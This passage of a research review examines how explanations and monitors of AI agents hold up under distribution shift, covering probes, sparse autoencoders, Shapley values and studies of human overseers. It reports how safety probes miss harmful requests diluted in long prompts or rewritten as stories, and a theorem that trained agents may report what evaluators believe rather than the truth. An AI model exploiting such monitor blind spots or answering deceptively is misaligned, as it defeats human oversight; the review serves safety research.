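| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request barely changes the average for a long prompt. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A request of 1,000 tokens averages 5 by itself but about −0.99 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but the harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

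The MultiMax probe avoids this by using only the highest-scoring token for each of its heads (separate scoring units). But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score, which may be why the 20-head version flagged most of the harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-average probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

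Kramár and colleagues trained the rolling-average probe only on shorter inputs, and it did almost as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. A better design can therefore sometimes replace examples from the new distribution. The design helped little with the other shift, and the rolling-average probe missed 42.5 per cent of attacks rewritten as stories. The best defence in these tests used the probe for clear cases and sent about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

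### New combinations of known concepts

A probe can also fail when every concept in the input is familiar but the combination is new. If ice appears only in the dark during training, a probe for ice can partly rely on darkness, and may then miss ice in daylight.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) studies this problem in both probes and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of active features, which ideally correspond to concepts a person can recognise. It learns a dictionary, with a direction for each feature, and an encoder, which determines which features are active. Both depend on the activations used for training.

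The researchers made synthetic activations from known concepts so they could check the answers. One experiment used 100 concepts, ten active at a time, compressed into 47 dimensions. The first concept occurred only with others from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. The task was to tell whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5, which guessing would get right about half the time.

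With at least 1,000 training examples, a linear probe was about 68 per cent accurate on the new combinations, and classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did worse. A classical method, which learns a dictionary and then searches for the best set of features for each input, reached about 88 per cent. In related tests, the same search was about 97 per cent accurate when it used the true dictionary, so the activations still contained the information.

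Increasing the training data from 100 to 100,000 examples did not close the gap between the autoencoders and the classical method. Keeping an autoencoder's dictionary but replacing its encoder with the search did not consistently help either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, because its directions don't match the true concepts. The classical method also has trouble finding the right directions when there are thousands of concepts.

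The tests on real language models were more reassuring but didn't include a shift. Average accuracy on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, was 94.6 per cent with autoencoder features, 95.6 with a probe on raw activations and 95.8 with the classical method. No public benchmark of ordinary text withholds known combinations of concepts from training, so the size of this problem in language models remains unknown.

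Explanations can vary even when the training data stays the same. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when only their random starting values differ. So before attributing a change in features to distribution shift, an overseer should check how much the features vary between training runs on the same data.

### Explanations that do transfer

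An explanation can stay accurate under a distribution shift if the shift doesn't change the relevant structure. In Friedman and colleagues' tests on Java, simplified models matched the original about as well on deeply nested functions as on the shallower ones in the training data. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text often contains clues to the right bracket, so the model depends less on tracking depth precisely. In the artificial bracket language, which has no such clues, simplified models matched the original less well when nesting was deeper than in training.

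Biderman and colleagues cite work that found consistent high-level mechanisms in language models of different sizes and at different stages of training, although the components varied. This is evidence that some explanations apply to more than one network, but it doesn't establish that they hold for different inputs.

The data needed to update an explanation for new conditions depends on the type of explanation. New Shapley values or a new simplification require only unlabelled inputs from deployment. A summary requires the agent to visit the new states, which is safe in a simulator but may not be safe on a real ramp. A probe usually needs labelled examples, which are hard to get for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

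### Changes in explanations as a sign of shift

Because explanations depend on data, a change in the explanations can reveal that the data have changed. Mougan and colleagues compare the Shapley values of a fixed model on old and new inputs, and define explanation shift as the statistical distance between the two sets of values.

In one test, a model learned to predict the product of two inputs, x₁x₂, plus a little noise. Both inputs had a mean of zero and were independent in the old data. In the new data, each had the same distribution as before, but their correlation was 0.2. With 50,000 samples each of old and new data, tests on the individual inputs found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the Shapley values found a significant change, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

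If a model computes the product exactly and the old data is the background, knowing only one input gives an expected output of zero. The two inputs therefore share the credit equally, and each has a Shapley value of x₁x₂/2. The average of this value rises from 0 to 0.1 when the correlation rises to 0.2, even though each input's own distribution stays the same.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Shapley values, since a direct test of the correlation would also have found the change easily. Their advantage is that they focus on what affects the model. An input that the model ignores has a Shapley value of zero before and after the shift, so a change in that input is not flagged.

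To detect shift from Shapley values, a monitor has to keep the background data fixed. If the temperature falls by 10 degrees everywhere, a linear model's Shapley values for temperature change when the background is the old data. If the monitor also updates the background, the mean μᵢ falls by 10 degrees too, so xᵢ − μᵢ and the Shapley values stay the same.

The method can't detect a change in consequences that doesn't change the inputs. Mougan and colleagues report that Shapley values reveal a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, but they trained a second model on the new outcomes for that test. A deployed agent with fixed parameters has no second model. If a wet road and black ice produce the same camera images and ice becomes more common, the agent's outputs and their explanations may stay the same while the danger grows.

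### Sparse autoencoders and unfamiliar inputs

A sparse autoencoder that can't explain an input may still be useful as a warning that the input is unusual. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measure this with an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here x is the network's activation, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and Dz is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x from its features. The reconstruction error is divided by s, its median on the training data. The second term measures how unusual the active features are, where pᵢ is the share of training examples in which feature i was active.

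This score depends directly on the training distribution, which is an advantage here. A feature active in 0.1 per cent of training examples has a weight of log 999, or about 6.9. If someone recalculated pᵢ after the feature had become active in 20 per cent of examples, its weight would fall to about 1.4. As with Shapley values, updating the reference data can therefore hide the shift.

Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model and its autoencoders on children's stories without spelling mistakes, then added typing errors to new stories. A randomly chosen altered story had a higher energy score than an unaltered one about 81.5 per cent of the time when 20 per cent of the words had errors, and 99.9 per cent of the time when 80 per cent did. For a standard measure of distance from the training data, the figures were 76.2 and 98.2 per cent. The energy score results were similar for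 autoencoders with different random starting values, because the score doesn't depend on any one feature having a stable meaning.

The separation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model that had probably seen many typing errors in training. Detecting successful attacks on its safety training was even harder. A detector that used only the number of extra active features correctly classified about 67 per cent of successful attacks and 68 per cent of unsuccessful ones.

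The energy score might also miss the new combinations that concerned Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Its second term adds up the features separately, so two common features that have never occurred together contribute no more than they would apart. Their combination would raise the score only if it increased the reconstruction error or activated other, rarer features. The score also measures novelty rather than stakes, so a bus in an unfamiliar colour could raise it just as an icy bend would.

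## Whether such explanations mislead overseers

An explanation that depends on training data does harm only if it leads someone to a worse decision. The delivery robot's overseer has to decide whether to let the robot onto the icy ramp and when to take control of it there. A faulty explanation may not change either decision. The overseer can also make a bad decision by reading too much into an accurate explanation.

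### False, incomplete and over-extended explanations

A false explanation misdescribes the agent even under the conditions it came from. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that summaries of teams can do this. Its baseline method shows each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately, and together these may not match the team's most likely behaviour. Suppose robot A cleans floor 1 while robot B cleans floor 2 on 40 per cent of days, A cleans floor 2 while B cleans floor 1 on 30 per cent, and A cleans floor 2 while B cleans floor 3 on the other 30 per cent. Each robot cleans floor 2 more often than any other, so the summary shows both of them there, which never happens.

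An incomplete explanation describes training accurately but leaves out states that matter at deployment. A summary of 50 trips is incomplete if none of them went down the ramp. An overseer who notices the gap can order more tests or keep the robot off the ramp.

Over-extension is the overseer's own mistake. After watching the robot do well in the corridor and at the crossing, the overseer wrongly concludes that it will also do well on the ramp, which the summary never covered. A better algorithm can correct a false explanation, but it won't prevent this mistake, because everything in the summary is already true.

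The argument that training-based explanations mislead overseers after a shift is mostly about over-extension. It has four premises:

1. The explanation reflects the states the agent visited in training.
2. The high-stakes states at deployment are elsewhere.
3. The overseer does not notice that the explanation leaves them out.
4. The overseer therefore trusts the agent too much, or takes control at the wrong moments.

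### Where explanations come from and where the stakes are

The first premise is true of most policy summaries, since Saulières describes their sequences as coming from the agent's interaction with its environment. It is less true of methods that also probe the agent with artificial inputs, such as off-manifold Shapley values.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) measures how well one kind of explanation applies in new environments. The researchers learned logical rules that approximate an agent's policy in a small simulated warehouse, then checked how often the rules applied to behaviour recorded in harder and larger warehouses. The rules generally covered fewer of the agent's decisions there, especially in the larger warehouses, though they had not necessarily become false.

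The second premise holds if, in deployment, more of the delivery robot's trips start near the ramp, but not if the robot just spends more time in the corridor.

The overseer may also help cause the shift. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) points out that people choose which questions to give a language model, so the deployment distribution depends on what they believe about it. In the paper's example, one model can answer only arithmetic questions. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user recognises the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. If the user concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. The more capable model does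 worse in use because the user misjudged where it would succeed. Similarly, an impressive summary of the delivery robot could lead someone to send it down the ramp.

### Do people notice what is missing?

Huang and colleagues tested how people react to omissions in Pong, where a state is high-stakes if the ball has almost reached the agent's paddle. They put together sets of supposedly high-stakes states by hand, each with at most one error, and divided 72 people among six conditions. One group saw a correct set. A second saw a set in which the agent took a wrong action, and a third saw a set that left out balls arriving from above. Two groups saw sets that included a less important state. The last group saw no states and learned only that the agent wins 95 per cent of the time.

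Showing the wrong action instead of the correct set significantly changed people's answers about whether they trusted the agent, would deploy it and thought it needed help. Leaving out a high-stakes state had no significant effect on any of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

People may have noticed more than their ratings show. When they were asked whether they would take control in particular situations, those who had seen a set that was missing a state or included an unimportant one tended to say yes more often than those who had seen the correct set, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

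A state can also be missing from a summary for different reasons. In Pong, a state was missing because the agent did not treat it as important, which is a flaw in the agent. The ramp may be missing only because no sampled trip went there, in which case the agent might handle it well or badly. An overseer who sees only the summary can't tell which reason applies.

Huang and colleagues propose that people who supervise an agent should trust it in high-stakes states like those where they have seen and approved its behaviour, and take control in any other state they consider high-stakes. This rule works for an unseen ramp if the overseer recognises the danger and remembers that the summary did not include the ramp. It fails when the dynamics change. An overseer following the rule would trust the robot at an icy crossing after approving its behaviour at the same crossing when dry.

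Studies give mixed evidence on how readily people overgeneralize from what they have seen a language model do. Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its response to another question and let them revise their prediction. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their prediction, so one success doesn't automatically make people expect success everywhere. But when mistakes had serious consequences, people became overconfident in the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4, after short interactions. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to decide that a language model simply can or can't do something.

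People also have trouble adjusting for unfamiliar inputs. *Warnings and Endorsements* describes an experiment in which participants corrected an AI's predictions. Inputs unlike the training data needed larger corrections, but participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs corrected both too similarly. Their answers were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind. The main difficulty was therefore telling the two kinds apart, which an overseer must also do when a robot alternates between corridors and ramps. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports Chiang and Yin's more worrying finding that people relied on a model more outside its training distribution, where it was less accurate.

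An overseer may also be unaware of having misunderstood an explanation. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals, including one that tried to lose lives quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from four types of explanation, with these results:

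| Explanation | Correct goal |
| --- | --- |
| Video of what the agent did in a similar training situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most influenced its action | 22.5% |

People gave 1,600 answers, of which 35 per cent were correct, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They were confident or very confident in 859 of the answers, but only 38 per cent of those were correct. They also found explanations no easier to understand when their answers were more accurate. The experiment had no distribution shift, so it shows that people can misread an explanation even under familiar conditions. The most successful method might be vulnerable to a shift because it looks for a similar situation in the training data, and for a robot on an icy ramp the closest match could be a wet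 ramp.

### When the agent starts in another room

Frost and colleagues changed the conditions between explanation and test. They trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, always starting in the same room. In the test it started in a different room and usually failed. Participants watched ten clips of the agent and then answered ten questions. Each question showed a test situation and three possible continuations, and participants picked the one they thought the agent had produced.

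One group watched randomly chosen clips from training. Another watched clips with high-stakes states, which Frost and colleagues defined as those where the policy had the lowest entropy. Neither set showed the agent in the room where the test began. The last group watched what Frost and colleagues call counterfactual trajectories, which they produced as follows:

1. Run the agent from its usual starting room and pause at a random point.
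2. Let a separate exploration policy move it for a fixed number of steps to a less familiar place.
3. Return control to the agent and record what it does.

These clips show what the agent would do from new starting points. Every starting point is reachable because the exploration policy uses only ordinary moves. In a second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given position.

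| Clips | Identified the agent's behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| High-stakes | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Counterfactual | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

Guessing would have scored 33 per cent on the first task. Frost and colleagues conclude that the random and high-stakes clips "actively misled" people. The scores were low partly because one of the wrong answers always showed a successful run, which people who had watched the agent succeed repeatedly would naturally pick. If the agent had still succeeded in the new room, the same reasoning would have led them to the right answer. The experiment therefore shows how wrong people can be when an agent's performance collapses, but not how often training clips mislead people across different kinds of shift.

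It also does not show that the clips created the false expectation, because no group went without clips. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants seemed to assume an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. The random and high-stakes clips may simply have failed to correct that assumption. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, since people did significantly better with counterfactual clips than with either other kind. But 36 per cent is hardly better than guessing, so the counterfactual clips may have removed a false belief without giving people an accurate one.

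Ten people per group is also very few, especially since each person's answers are likely to be related. In an extreme case, each person might pick one type of continuation at random and choose it every time. Even then, a score as low as 4 per cent would be surprising, because the chance that none of the ten would pick the agent's real behaviour is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent. A score of 15 per cent would be much less surprising, because the chance that at most two people would pick the right one is 30 per cent.

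The groups did not differ significantly on the second task, which used two agents that could each succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any group was.

### Judging whether an agent has improved

In a larger experiment, people generalised too far from an accurate demonstration. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, analysed data from 280 people who corrected an agent's moves in a small grid. The agent earned or lost points by collecting coloured balls, lost points for entering lava and lost a small amount for each step. Over five rounds, the system searched previously trained policies for one that agreed with the person's corrections and offered it as an update. Participants knew that an update could make the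 agent worse.

Most participants watched the old and new policies side by side before choosing between them. One group watched on the board where they had given corrections, another on a random board, and another on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. Solomon and colleagues then compared each choice with the policies' average scores on 18 boards.

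A demonstration can be accurate about one situation and a poor guide to others. When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw the original board chose correctly only 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for those who saw the board with the greatest difference. The original board was better for judging performance on that board: when an update improved performance there, people who saw it chose correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who saw the board with the greatest difference.

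People didn't seem to notice this weakness. All three groups that saw the demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them overall, and the group that saw the original board gave the highest ratings for understanding how their corrections had changed the agent. An overseer's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it will help them in new conditions.

The p-values probably overstate the certainty of these comparisons because the tests counted each person's repeated choices as separate observations. Finding the most revealing board also required the true scoring rule and a simulator, which the system could have used to calculate which policy was better and tell the participants. The method is more useful when the system can find where two policies behave differently but a person must judge which behaviour is better.

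### From trust to taking control

A false belief matters only if it changes what the overseer does. On the icy ramp, crawling is worth 100 and normal speed −100. Suppose taking control subtracts 10 and a human operator would always make the robot crawl. The overseer should then take control if the chance of the robot choosing normal speed is above 10/200, or 5 per cent. After watching 50 faultless trips on dry floors, the overseer might put that chance at 1 per cent and leave the robot alone. If the true chance on ice is 50 per cent, leaving it alone yields 90 less on average than taking control.

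Experiments support the link between belief and action. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) finds that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy strongly predict whether they delegate tasks to it. Their confidence in their own ability did not predict delegation once those beliefs were accounted for.

Huang and colleagues found that showing people an agent's high-stakes states can improve their decisions about when to take control from it. They showed 60 people two policies for driving on a simulated highway. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps and the worse one about once every 640, but the worse one also failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw each policy in ten high-stakes states, another saw it in random states, and a third watched it drive for a minute. Only the first group took control significantly more often from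 the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not significantly.

In high-stakes test scenes, people who had seen high-stakes states took control of both the better and the worse policy less often than the other groups did. This is helpful when a policy drives well, but a summary with this effect could be dangerous if it leaves out the states where the agent fails after a shift. Neither of Huang and colleagues' studies tested this, because the environment stayed the same in both.

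Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy whose high-stakes states make no sense will fail outside its training distribution. But sensible high-stakes states don't guarantee that a policy will generalize. The CoinRun agent, for example, could look sensible in every high-stakes state it met during training and still run past the coin at deployment.

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, designed summaries specifically for a person who can stop an agent. In their model, the person can take control for a set number of steps at a fixed cost. Their method looks for a small set of recorded episodes that makes the agent's other behaviour easy to predict. It trains a simple model on the states and actions in a candidate summary and scores the summary by

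(1/n) Σᵢ log P(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where P(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability the simple model gives to the agent's real action in each of n other recorded states. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines parts of good candidates, searches for the summary with the highest score.

To test this, Menkes and colleagues built a driving agent that drove well in three lanes but only accelerated or only braked in the leftmost lane. Participants watched a five-episode summary and then chose in which of two scenes they should take control. Those who saw a high-scoring summary did better than those who saw a low-scoring one (160 people, p = 0.02). But the recorded data included driving in the left lane, so the experiment tested how to select evidence of a known flaw, not what happens when that evidence is missing.

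A pilot study also found that dramatic events can distort judgement. When a summary contained collisions, people tended to match it with other scenes that had collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes. Even without distribution shift, an overseer who sees one crash may pay too little attention to less striking aspects of the agent's behaviour.

### Agents that explain themselves

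If the agent can answer questions, an overseer could ask it whether the ramp is icy instead of relying on a separate summary. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether developers can train an agent to answer such questions honestly. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. Developers can reward only answers they can evaluate, and some facts are latent, meaning developers can't observe them directly.

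An agent can therefore earn the same reward in training either by reporting what it believes or by predicting what its evaluator will believe and reporting that. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator. Suppose a human evaluator correctly judges the condition of every ramp in training, but at deployment mistakes black ice for water. An honest robot that had detected the ice would report ice, while an evaluation simulator would report water, and the evaluator couldn't detect that this answer was false.

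Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under another distribution. This holds for any training method that doesn't favor some agents over others when all of them perform optimally in training.

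The theorem bears on self-explaining agents because it shows how a shift can turn accurate answers into false ones, though it does not establish how likely this is. It does not cover a method that favours honest agents for some other reason, perhaps by using evidence from inside the network. The proof also assumes that the agent and its developers agree on the facts, and it covers only questions about facts in the environment, such as whether the ramp is icy, rather than questions about why the robot turned left. The theorem does not apply to HIGHLIGHTS or Shapley values, which an outside program computes without asking the agent.

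### Presenting explanations differently

The simplest remedy for over-extension is to state what the explanation covers. A summary of the delivery robot could include a note that it comes from 50 trips, none on the ramp. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested the effect of telling people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The study had 225 participants, and the tasks were detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could improve joint accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and making them rely on it more where it was accurate. However, nobody knows how well the robot performs on an untested ramp, so the note can only warn overseers that the ramp is untested.

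People may also forget the warning. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust settled at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, and they tended to forget limitations they had never experienced. Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodic reminders. An overseer who reads about the ramp once and then watches months of trouble-free corridor trips may also need reminders.

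An explainer can also reweight the selection of clips to match deployment. Suppose that in Menkes and colleagues' method, the simple model gives the robot's real action a probability of 0.9 everywhere except on the ramp, where it gives 0.01. That error lowers the summary's average score by 0.001 × log 90 = 0.0045 under the training distribution, which is so little that the algorithm could leave out ramp clips. Under the deployment distribution, it lowers the score by 0.2 × log 90 = 0.90, so the algorithm is much more likely to include them. As with any density ratio, this works only if the old records contain the ramp. An overseer who has to step in at short notice should also keep some rare states with large action gaps, even if reweighting would drop them.

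Showing diverse reachable states can fill some of the gaps in the records. Frost and colleagues' experiment supports this, but their case was easy because they had programmed the exploration policy to reach every part of the grid evenly. With ten random starting points and rooms of equal size, the chance of missing any given room is about 6 per cent if there are four rooms and about 90 per cent if there are 100. In a large environment, the explainer therefore needs an estimate of which states are likely at deployment, or a way to pick the high-stakes ones from a much larger set of clips.

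Frost and colleagues also expect the method to fail if deployment starts in states that were unreachable in training, or if the dynamics change everywhere. Clips of the robot exploring a dry ramp would still be misleading about an icy one. The explainer would then need an accurate simulator or tests under the new conditions.

Warnings given while the agent is running don't depend on the overseer's memory. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, people's predictions came 35 per cent closer to the best ones when they were told that an input was unlike the training data, 28 per cent closer when they were told that an input was familiar, and 49 per cent closer when they got both kinds of message. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that people trusted a health model's predictions less, and were less willing to act on them, when it showed a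 low confidence score.

These studies concerned single predictions, which give people more time to think than a moving robot does. The system also has to detect that an input is unfamiliar before it can warn anyone, and black ice that looks like a wet road may not trigger a warning. If the system flags every unfamiliar input, the overseer may start to ignore the warnings. It could give priority to unfamiliar states with large action gaps, but the agent's estimates of those gaps are least reliable where it has little experience. People can supply some of the missing knowledge. For example, an engineer who knows that ice is dangerous can mark the ramp as high-stakes before the robot has been there.
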